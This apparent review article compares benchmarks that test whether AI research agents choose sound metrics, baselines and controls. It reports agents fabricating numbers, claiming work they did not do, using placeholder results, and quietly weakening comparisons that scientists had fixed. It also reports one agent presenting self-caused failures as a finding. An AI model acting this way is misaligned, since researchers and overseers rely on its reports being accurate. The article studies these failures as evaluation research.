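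Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested the role of memory more directly, with 18 multiple-choice questions about the activity of genes in individual cells. They edited the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or to make it support a different one, and ran the same agents again. Agents using Claude models answered 95% of questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They answered correctly and also responded to both changes in only 41% of cases. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on memory instead.

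The problem may be smaller in FIRE-Bench, since multiple-choice questions are easier to guess and biology has more well-known facts to recall. But Zhang and Li's basic argument still applies. Two agents can do the same analysis and give the same answer on the original data, even if only one would have changed its answer had the data been different. No grader can tell them apart from that one run. FIRE-Bench could borrow the method by secretly replacing the model under study with one trained to do best in the middle of a text. An agent that still reported a U-shaped curve would have been relying on memory or ignoring its results.

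An agent can also use its data and still give the wrong explanation. In simulated discovery tasks, *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports this in 4 of 20 runs with its main model and 3 of 8 with other models. Scoring the outcome under a single set of conditions couldn't reveal this error.

### Questions that someone has already answered

FIRE-Bench needs a published finding for every task. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* defends this kind of answer key for tests based on reproducing papers, arguing that a published claim gives a stronger check than a metric the agent chose itself. If an agent tries four analyses and reports the most impressive result, it gains nothing unless that result happens to match the paper.

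The drawback is that an agent can't get credit for discovering something new. *EurekaBench* (2026) has the same limitation, since valid findings count only if they answer a question in its rubric. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tries to avoid it by treating the paper as a study to surpass and giving scores above 50 for evidence stronger than the paper's. A grader then has to judge whether the agent's evidence is stronger, which is the kind of judgement that matching claims was supposed to avoid. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that all such reference points exist because a person has already done the work.

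Du and Chung partly avoided this problem by giving Station two questions with no source paper and comparing its findings with papers that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One question was how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for cats, through training data that seem unrelated to it. Station's agents found that the transfer was strongest when the trained add-on to the model was of intermediate size, as human researchers also reported. The models couldn't have remembered this result. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer when the add-on was too large. Du and Chung believe this finding is new, so they had no published result to compare it with and had to check it themselves.

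## Into the Unknown: scientists set the conditions and the agent designs the study

*Into the Unknown*, a test from October 2026, gives agents research questions that have no published answer key, so it uses conditions that an expert sets in advance. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. They chose directions that, to their knowledge, nobody had published, and specified what a good follow-up would have to establish. Agents then carried out the studies and wrote the papers.

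Most of the directions come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. But all the experiments run on a computer, so choosing a comparison works much as it does in machine learning.

### What the task specification contains

The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a task specification. The specification describes the research direction and lists what must stay the same as in the original paper, so that results remain comparable, and what the agent may design. It also states the success conditions, the files the agent must submit, and rules of conduct, such as requiring every number in the agent's paper to be traceable to a log.

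One direction concerns SNAP, a method for modelling the forces between atoms. The agent must keep SNAP's energy formula but may design a new way of describing an atom's surroundings, which is the formula's input. For the strongest result, the new version must match the old one's accuracy using at most half the training data on the more complex groups of atomic structures.

About half of the 15 directions are exploratory, such as finding where a plasma theory stops agreeing with detailed simulations. These directions have no single metric to optimise, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

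### One direction to optimise and one to explore

Research direction P11 concerns Projected Hessian Learning, which trains models to predict a molecule's energy and how that energy curves as the atoms move. The full curvature takes a lot of computation, so the method samples it along random directions called probes, using one probe per molecule in each training step. The agent has to use fewer probes without making the model worse.

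P10 concerns a quantum-computing method for calculating a Berry phase, an angle that a quantum system picks up when its conditions change slowly and then return to where they started. In the reference cases, the angle is close to 0 for an ordinary state and close to π for a "topological" one. The agent must find how much hardware noise it takes to make the method give the wrong answer.

| | P11: fewer probes | P10: tolerance to noise |
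|---|---|---|
| Main metric, set by the scientist | Probe evaluations per training step, averaged over training | Noise level at which the method's answer fails |
| Target, set by the scientist | A fifth of the original number; a third or a half earns partial credit | None |
| Baseline, set by the scientist | The original method, which the agent reimplements | The same method without noise, on reference cases |
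| Other conditions, set by the scientist | On each of three datasets, gradient variance at most twice the baseline's and equivalent accuracy for energies, forces and curvature | Noise in the measurements of both parts of the phase, simulated in the circuits themselves |
| Left to the agent | How to allocate probes, what margin counts as equivalent, how to classify borderline variance | How to sample the noise levels and locate the threshold |

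P11 is close to a fixed-metric task, and the details of its metric rule out some choices that would flatter an agent's results. Suppose the original method uses 100 probes per step, and an agent's method uses 10 in the first half of training and 50 in the second. The agent could truthfully report a tenfold saving for the first half, but the metric uses the average over all of training, which is 30 probes per step, so the measured saving is about 3.3-fold.

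The scientist also anticipated a misleading baseline. An agent might draw the random probes differently, for example by using coin flips instead of a bell curve, which can reduce noise without extra computation. It then has to compare its method with a baseline that uses the same kind and number of probes, so that readers can tell this improvement from a real saving.

The agent decides more in P10. GPT-5.6-Sol tested 68 noise settings, with 24 seeded runs at each, and estimated the threshold by interpolation. Auditors who read its logs thought it had too few samples to support that estimate. The test therefore evaluates the agent's design indirectly, by whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

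### What the scientists corrected

The scientists described their directions in a few sentences, Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The paper labels 15 of the edits as concerning metrics and statistical evidence, and another five as concerning data, baselines and controls. The edits give some idea of where a recent model goes wrong when it sets up a comparison.

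One direction asks whether the way people perceive large colour differences follows the eye's three types of cone cell. The draft compared the cone-based model with a single alternative, but the scientist required five, with the model judged against whichever fitted best. In P10, the draft added noise to only one of the two parts of the phase, so the threshold would have described mainly that part. For a quantum algorithm, the draft specified counts of three kinds of gate, but the software produces circuits made of a different kind.

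Another correction changed what counts as a tie. The draft of P11 required the new model's errors to be "statistically indistinguishable" from the baseline's. An agent can meet that condition by running very few trials, because noisy results rarely differ significantly. The scientist replaced it with an equivalence criterion that the agent must state before seeing the results.

Nobody counted the metrics and baselines the draft got right, so the edits don't yield an error rate. The model also worked from very short descriptions. Still, the single alternative in the colour study is the kind of weak baseline that McGreivy and Hakim found in published papers, and an expert caught it before anyone ran the experiment.

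### Integrity, completeness and sufficiency

The specification's conditions become a rubric of small questions written for that direction. The judge, GPT-6-Astra, reads the paper, code and logs and answers each question four times. A question is passed if at least three answers are favourable. The judge also has to justify each answer in writing and point to its evidence, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study of the same submissions.

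The items belong to three conditions:

- *Integrity*: the work contains no fabrication or claims that nobody can verify.
- *Completeness*: the agent has handed in everything a grader needs.
- *Sufficiency*: the study meets the scientist's success conditions.

For each condition *k*, the score is the share of items passed:

pₖ = items passed / items in condition *k*

A submission needs pₖ = 1 to pass strict grading and pₖ ≥ 0.9 to pass lenient grading. The main result counts only submissions that pass all three conditions under strict grading.

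This standard is very demanding. GPT-6-Astra, which was also one of the agents, passed 83.6% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. If a rubric had 20 such items and an agent passed each independently at that rate, it would pass all 20 in about 3% of attempts and at least 18 in about 34%. Real items aren't independent, but the example shows why strict scores can all be zero even when agents differ a lot. The 90% rule can be too lenient, because a paper can pass it while missing its main scientific target if that target is only one item among many.

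### What the nine agents achieved

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work. None of the 135 submissions passed all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Sufficiency, strict | Sufficiency, 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 3 |
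| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five other agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The integrity failures are weak evidence of how well agents choose metrics. The most common were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). The judge flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 21 submissions, none from the three top-ranked agents.

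The sufficiency scores are more relevant, and 12 of the 135 submissions came close to what the scientist wanted. But these scores also mix several abilities. In all, 83 submissions missed a scientific target, and more than half failed a requirement to reproduce a baseline. An agent that is given the right baseline but can't get it to work has an execution problem. GLM-5.3 had this problem on P10, where one of its noiseless runs gave a phase of 0.21π instead of π, so it could not have measured a meaningful noise threshold. The published scores also combine optimising and exploratory directions, so they don't show whether agents do worse when they have to design more of the experiment.

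Nobody knows whether all the conditions can be met. ResearchGym's designers could put the withheld methods back and check that they worked, but no person has done these 15 studies. On P11, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to cut the number of probes fivefold. It then ran a new study of a twofold cut, with five training runs, and clearly stated that the result was partial. The auditors found no fault with how it checked its work or kept to the task, but its submission still fell short of the target, which may be impossible to meet.

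Some agents changed the comparison even though the scientist had fixed it. In one direction, the agent had to compare a quantum model of a plasma with an independent calculation from a classical plasma equation. After many attempts, Kimi-K3 instead compared the quantum model with a classical version of the same model. An audit found that agents reduced the required work in this or similar ways in 21 of 64 runs.

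The rules on reporting seem to have helped in at least one case. Claude Opus 5 developed a method for choosing which measurements to take next. It found that with 1,000 measurements, the method had the lowest percentage error of those it compared, but with 50, the error was 2,085%, against 331% for an existing method. The agent noted that reporting only the result at 1,000 would be selective reporting, which the specification forbade. We can't tell from one example how often agents follow such a rule, but the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested had no comparable rule and often reported whichever results were significant.

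### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6-Astra graded its own submissions and came first on every measure that separated the agents, which makes the ranking less certain. The main result still holds because, even if GPT-6-Astra favoured its own work, it failed all 15 of its own papers.

To check the judge, the designers gave the original scientists anonymous papers by three agents and split their comments into separate points.

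| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the direction's goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

Perfect agreement on the first question is limited evidence that the judge, GPT-6-Astra, is reliable. The scientists had helped write the rubrics, and the comparison treats their points as criticisms. A judge that failed everything would agree with every criticism, so the study can't show whether GPT-6-Astra is too strict. It also can't show whether GPT-6-Astra favors its own work, because the three agents were Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

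A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded 52 of the same submissions, but the comparison covered only each judge's consistency. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

### One rubric for every topic

A general rubric takes much less work, because the designer writes it only once. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) draws its 201 topics from workshops at leading machine learning conferences. The agent gets a workshop's description, proposes its own idea, runs experiments and writes a paper, so it chooses the question as well as the metrics and baselines. Two language models score every paper from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality.

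Chen and colleagues ran the full process on only ten of the topics. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 7.75 for clarity, 4.05 for soundness and 4.70 overall. In a separate test of the experiments alone, a coding agent used invented or placeholder results in eight of ten tasks. The two judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and another of the models tested.

Ten experienced human reviewers also scored the papers. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's scores did not differ from a reviewer's significantly more than two reviewers' scores differed from each other, and took this as evidence of good agreement. The P11 scientist rejected this standard, which is just as easy to meet with few papers.

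The general rubric scores soundness but doesn't specify what soundness requires for a particular question. A judge would have to know without help that a new kind of probe needs its own baseline, or that one alternative to the cone model isn't enough. The judge might also accept an average error that hides a loss of accuracy on one of P11's three datasets. A question-specific rubric lists these requirements, so the judge only has to check the paper for them.

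But a question-specific rubric works only for a question an expert has already thought through, and it is worse at measuring whether the result matters. For the SNAP direction, the judge was confident that a paper had grounded its method in earlier work, because the paper compared the method with several existing ones. The scientist replied that the paper summarised those existing methods without explaining how they motivated the new one.

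### Does disclosure give away the formulation?

Because the agent sees the success conditions, it doesn't have to do much of the problem formulation. The specification for colour perception, for example, lists five alternatives, so the agent never has to realise that one is too few. A good score would therefore show that the agent can carry out a well-planned comparison, but not that it could have planned one.

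The designers disclosed the conditions so that the difficulty would come from carrying out the research, not from "privileged information" hidden from the agent. They also point out that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. This is a good reason to disclose conventions, such as which quantum gates to count, because a capable researcher could easily guess them wrong. The case for disclosing controls is weaker, since a capable researcher should be able to work them out.

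The disclosure also seems to have been incomplete. *Into the Unknown* says the specification fully states the rubric's conditions, but its own audit notes that in one direction the rubric used numerical margins the agent had not seen. An agent could lose marks there for missing a threshold it was never given.

One direction lets the agent find its own dataset and grades that choice. The task is to apply a statistical method for very large datasets to a new field. The agent must record and justify its choice of dataset before running the experiments, and the judge then assesses whether the data require a new version of the method. The scientist's edit discourages the agent from choosing easy datasets that a standard version could handle.

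Designers could extend this by running each task twice, once with the list of controls and once without. The difference in scores would roughly show how much the agent depends on the scientist's formulation. The 135 submissions took an average of about 14 hours each, so this would take a lot of time but would not be impractical. The judge would also have to credit good controls that the scientist had not listed, or an agent would lose marks for a sound alternative, as it can in SCOPE.

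## Shadow evaluations: nothing fixed but the question, and its authors as judges

A designer can avoid giving away the controls by giving the agent only a question. Someone then has to judge the result without a metric, a list of conditions or a published finding to check it against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues use what they call *shadow evaluations*. An agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors, who have already spent months on that question, review the result as they would a conference submission.

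The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online. It picks its own metrics, baselines and datasets, and the reviewers don't mark those choices separately. If a reviewer notices a bad choice, it lowers the general marks for quality or significance.

### Two questions and six days

Both papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit to run the model, additional credit for GPUs, and full web access.

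The "Personas" question was whether one can break a language model's personality into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as a bank's payments. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when new data make the model less accurate, without knowing the right answers for those data.

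The questions came with background that made them less open-ended than the term suggests. The TabPFN agent was told of several existing detectors and warned that many of them also raise an alarm at harmless changes. This gave it some of its baselines and a strong hint about what to measure. The Personas agent had to test at least one behaviour it hadn't trained for, but it chose the traits and how to measure them itself.

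David Africa, a co-author of the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the TabPFN paper, wrote the reviews.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak accept.

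### The comparisons the agents set up

The Personas agent studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa objected that these looked hand-picked and that the agent should have had a principled basis for choosing them, such as an established model of personality. When the agent expanded the set to ten traits, its results no longer held.

Its main metric was the share of a model's words that appeared on a list of words typical of the trait. Africa called this "a weak and potentially circular measure", because the agent had also trained the model on text typical of the trait. If the training text for cheerfulness were full of "wonderful" and "delighted", a model that learned only to insert those words would score well, even if readers found its answers no more cheerful than before. The agent also used language models as judges, but only as supporting evidence for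 some of the runs.

The agent did better on baselines after an automated reviewer rejected its draft. It gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. In the final paper, the agent concedes that when both methods have the same capacity, changing weights works no better than activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. Africa still wanted another control, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, to show whether the effects came from the traits or from fine-tuning in general.

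The TabPFN agent tested a few internal signals, mostly on data it had altered. None worked well, and it concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tested don't work, so it was probably right about them but wrong to generalise.

The agent then recommended a detector based on the model's confidence, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful change above a random harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector beat two existing ones on the artificial changes, but the agent didn't compare them on the real ones. The agent had also written its own version of one of the two, D3M, although the original code was public, so part of its detector's win over D3M may come from a weak baseline.

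Both agents also drew conclusions too early. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, because the first of three planned methods gave some positive results. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. Small tests are a poor basis for rejecting an approach, because they can miss real effects. If a signal differed between harmful and harmless changes by half a standard deviation, a standard significance test with 20 examples of each would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 of each. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so hasty rejections left them with the least interesting ones.

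The two agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

### Criticism without repair

The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model, which received only the finished paper and a review form. Its final reviews included many of the same objections that the human experts raised.

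| Fault | Human reviewer | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of traits | "appear hand-picked" | "the friendliest possible case" |
| Word-list metric | "potentially circular" | "how does a fixed lexicon measure verbosity rather than topic?" |
| Conclusion from failed signals | "proof by example" | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
| Rewritten baselines | Asked why the agent hadn't used the public code | Objected that the results rested on reimplementations |

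The agents rarely changed the design in response. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until the paper was honest about its weaknesses, and Nguyen commended that honesty. None of the fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance, yet both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem was that the automated reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

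A test that only asked agents to find the faults in a given comparison would probably have missed all this, since these agents could name the faults but not design a better comparison. Their reviewer may not have had good judgment, though. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

### A second model, and newer evidence

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The new agent found a dataset with a real change in it, a clear improvement. It also registered its hypotheses before testing them. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

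Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, with newer models and more papers. They don't appear to have published another such evaluation by early December 2026.

Other tests suggest that newer models are better at design. *TasteVal* (2026) gives models a research problem and has them design the experiments, and the best model beats the human expert baseline. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their research questions mostly were not.

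*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) found nearly the reverse. The study had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, which, like SCOPE's, counts a sound but different plan as a miss.

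Even a much better first design might not have saved the shadow papers. Both reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The problems began when the first results were disappointing, and a test of proposals ends before that stage.

### Reviewers who had their own answer

Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the work, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and both co-wrote the study. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an aside that Africa would have left out of an official review. A reviewer who hadn't written a paper on the same question might not have objected to this.

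This probably doesn't explain the rejections. The circular metric and the overly broad conclusion from a few failed signals would be faults in anyone's paper, and the agents' own reviewer found them without having seen the originals. Zhong and colleagues also had experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and the AI proposals with ideas not found in any human paper did worst. Blinding removes prejudice against a known AI author, though reviewers may still prefer familiar ideas.

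The reasons for the failures are less certain than the grades. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment, or became locked into an early belief. The rules may also have contributed by pushing the agents towards negative results, since they had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon drive runaway progress in AI research, and they acknowledge this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The team has published the reviews and survey responses, but not the logs and agent-written paper for the project that was still unpublished.

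### How often do experts agree?

Ordinary peer review would avoid some of these biases, but it is noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

These two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. The second committee then rejects half of the first committee's choices, or 12.5% of all papers, and accepts another 12.5% that the first rejected, so the two disagree on 25% in total. Committees that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real ones did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

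This noise matters most for papers near the borderline. The shadow papers were well below it, and both reviewers were confident, so a second opinion would probably have led to the same decision. Once agents write papers that are nearly good enough, a single review of each will be much weaker evidence of quality. Developers could also submit many papers to blind review and publicise only the acceptances, which would be post-hoc selection by the developer instead of the agent.

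*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on research proposals before anyone had run an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Keeping only the judgments that researchers had marked as strongly confident left 92 pairs in which one proposal was judged better than the other. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

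On 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 may have done little or no better than guessing. In a November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang found two newer models near chance and one below it. Models that are much better at mathematics and coding have shown no clear progress on this test.

The human figure is probably too high, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs that people found clear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, built from 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The larger number of proposals reduces sampling error, but the labels come from conference reviewers' soundness scores, so noise in peer review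 carries over into the labels.

### What it would cost to be sure

One remedy for unreliable judges is to ask more of them and take a majority vote. If each of *n* judges (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. Reaching 95% takes about 9 judgments if each is 77% accurate, and about 65 if each is 60% accurate. Here "right" means matching the experts' label, since nobody knows which proposal would have led to better research.

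Models are much cheaper than experts, but 65 model judgments may be less of a bargain than they seem, because the calculation assumes independent errors and judges with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model judge favours ambitious-sounding proposals, and this always leads it to the wrong answer on 20% of pairs. On the other 80%, each vote is right 75% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but extra votes help much less because they can't correct the errors on the first 20%.

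| Votes | Independent, 77% each | Independent, 60% each | 60% on average, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| 65 | over 99.9% | 95% | 80% |

Adding more votes can't raise the last column above 80%, because the judges all give the same wrong answer on the remaining pairs. Checking a judge's consistency wouldn't reveal these errors, because a judge that keeps giving the same grade, as GPT-6-Astra usually did in *Into the Unknown*, may be reliable or merely biased. Using models from different developers would help only to the extent that their biases differ.

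People also share biases. Researchers in one field learn to admire the same methods, and a discussion like the one in *TASTE* can spread one persuasive person's mistake to the whole group. Independent judges are especially hard to find for shadow evaluations, because very few people have spent months on an unpublished question. The TabPFN paper has four authors and the Personas paper has seven, and each team chose its approach together, so nine independent experts on either question may not exist.

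The judging also takes a lot of time. Kapoor and Narayanan report that their team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, in addition to the reviewers' work, for only two papers.

### Grading by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, the research group behind InnovationEval, grades models by hand on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its graders don't need months on each question, because they know what they would accept from a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, but their work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had handed it in.

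The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Its numbers may have been accurate, but they partly reflected the text limit it had set.

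Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The gap may reflect skills that benchmarks don't measure, but it could also reflect the preferences of Epoch's staff. A second group of graders could help to establish whether it does.

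In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, much as the shadow agents did with their early experiments. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Replacing Epoch's graders with one of these models would save many hours, but its 65 votes would mostly reflect that same preference.

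## EvalResearchBench: judging a metric by how well it predicts

An agent's choice of metric is easier to judge if the metric has a specific purpose and somebody can check how well it serves that purpose. In *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), the purpose is prediction. An agent builds a cheap test of language models, and a program checks how closely the test's results match those of established benchmarks that cost far more to run, so no expert has to read the agent's work.

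Zhang and colleagues are interested in AI systems that improve themselves. Every new version of such a system needs testing, and running a full set of complex benchmarks each time is slow and expensive. People avoid this by picking a small sample of questions or designing a cheaper substitute. The researchers wanted to know whether agents can do the same.

### Building and freezing an evaluator

The agent has three hours, $100 to spend on its own reasoning and another $100 for trying out questions. It must produce an *evaluator*, which consists of at least 100 questions, graders that mark the answers, and weights that combine the marks. The evaluator gives each model three scores, for coding, reasoning and "co-work" (professional tasks such as gathering information and writing documents). The agent may reuse existing questions or write its own.

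While it works, the agent can run its questions on four language models and compare the results with published scores on six benchmarks. It then freezes the evaluator and can no longer change the questions, graders or weights. The designers run the frozen evaluator on 13 models, nine of which the agent could not test. They compare the results with scores on 14 benchmarks, eight of which are sealed targets whose scores the agent never saw. Freezing serves the same purpose as preregistration but is stricter, because a program leaves no room to reinterpret the plan.

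The agent therefore chooses the whole metric, including what to ask, how to mark the answers and how much each question counts. The designers, not the agent, supply the baseline, which is a sample of existing questions.

### Matching the level and matching the order

An evaluator can agree with a benchmark about how high the scores are or about which models are better. Zhang and colleagues measure both. If *x* stands for the evaluator's scores and *y* for the benchmark's, with means x̄ and ȳ, the first measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, multiplied by 100:

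Concordance score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Identical scores give 100, and opposite orderings give a negative number. The last term lowers the result when the evaluator's scores are too high or too low overall.

The second measure uses only the order. Of the *N* pairs of models that the benchmark scores differently, the evaluator puts *C* in the same order and gives *T* a tie:

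Pairwise agreement = (C + ½T) / N

Suppose an evaluator gives three models scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the benchmark gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both rank the models in the same order, so pairwise agreement is 100%. The means are 0.4 and 0.6, the variances are 0.0267 and 0.0067, and the covariance is 0.0133. The concordance score is 100 × (2 × 0.0133) / (0.0267 + 0.0067 + (0.6 − 0.4)²), or about 36. The table compares this evaluator with three others on the same benchmark.

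| Evaluator's scores | Concordance score | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 36 | 100% |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 80 | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The third evaluator ranks the worst model above the middle one and still gets a higher concordance score than the first, which ranks all three correctly. Pairwise agreement is probably more useful to someone who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. But it gives a pair of models that differ by a tenth of a point the same weight as a pair that differ by forty points.

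### How well the evaluators predicted

Nine agents each built an evaluator, and eight of the evaluators produced a full set of scores. The designers' baseline, Random120, is a random sample of 120 public questions.

| Built by | Concordance, 6 visible benchmarks | Concordance, 8 sealed | Concordance, all 14 | Pairwise agreement, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 69.5% |
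| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 21.8 | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 63.5% |
| Random120 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 68.3% |

The best evaluators order about 75% of pairs of models correctly. The maximum is 91%, because the benchmarks sometimes disagree. If one coding benchmark ranks model A above model B and another ranks B above A, a single coding score can't match both. An evaluator that gave every model the same score would get 50%, so the best agent got about 60% of the way from 50% to 91%.

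The concordance scores look much worse, but they are harder to interpret because nobody has worked out the highest achievable score. It is certainly well below 100, because the same six models average 87.6% on one of the coding benchmarks and 0.75% on another, and no single set of coding scores can be close to both.

Claude Fable 5.1 leads on the visible benchmarks but comes fourth on the sealed ones, where Grok 4.7 leads. The two groups contain different benchmarks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 fitted its evaluator too closely to the visible ones. Random120 offers a check for such overfitting because its designers drew the questions without using any benchmark scores. The agents' average lead over Random120 is about 8 points on the visible benchmarks and about 4 on the sealed ones, so roughly half of their advantage seems not to have carried over.

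Each agent had only one run, and the top four overall concordance scores are within about a point of each other. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 90 of GPT-6 Astra's 112 questions at random, its concordance score varied with a standard deviation of 2.1. The score would probably vary more in a second run with entirely different questions. The order of the leaders also depends on how the designers average the results, as it does in AIRS-Bench. On the twelve models that Random120 covers, Grok 4.7 leads GPT-6 Astra by a point if every benchmark is weighted equally, but trails it by four if every domain is. So even when agents choose their own metrics, the designers still have to choose how to score those metrics.

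### Why a random sample does so well

On the twelve models, only four of the eight agent-built evaluators ordered more pairs correctly than Random120, one of them by just 0.2 percentage points. Seven had a higher concordance score than Random120. In coding, Random120's concordance score was nearly equal to the best agent's.

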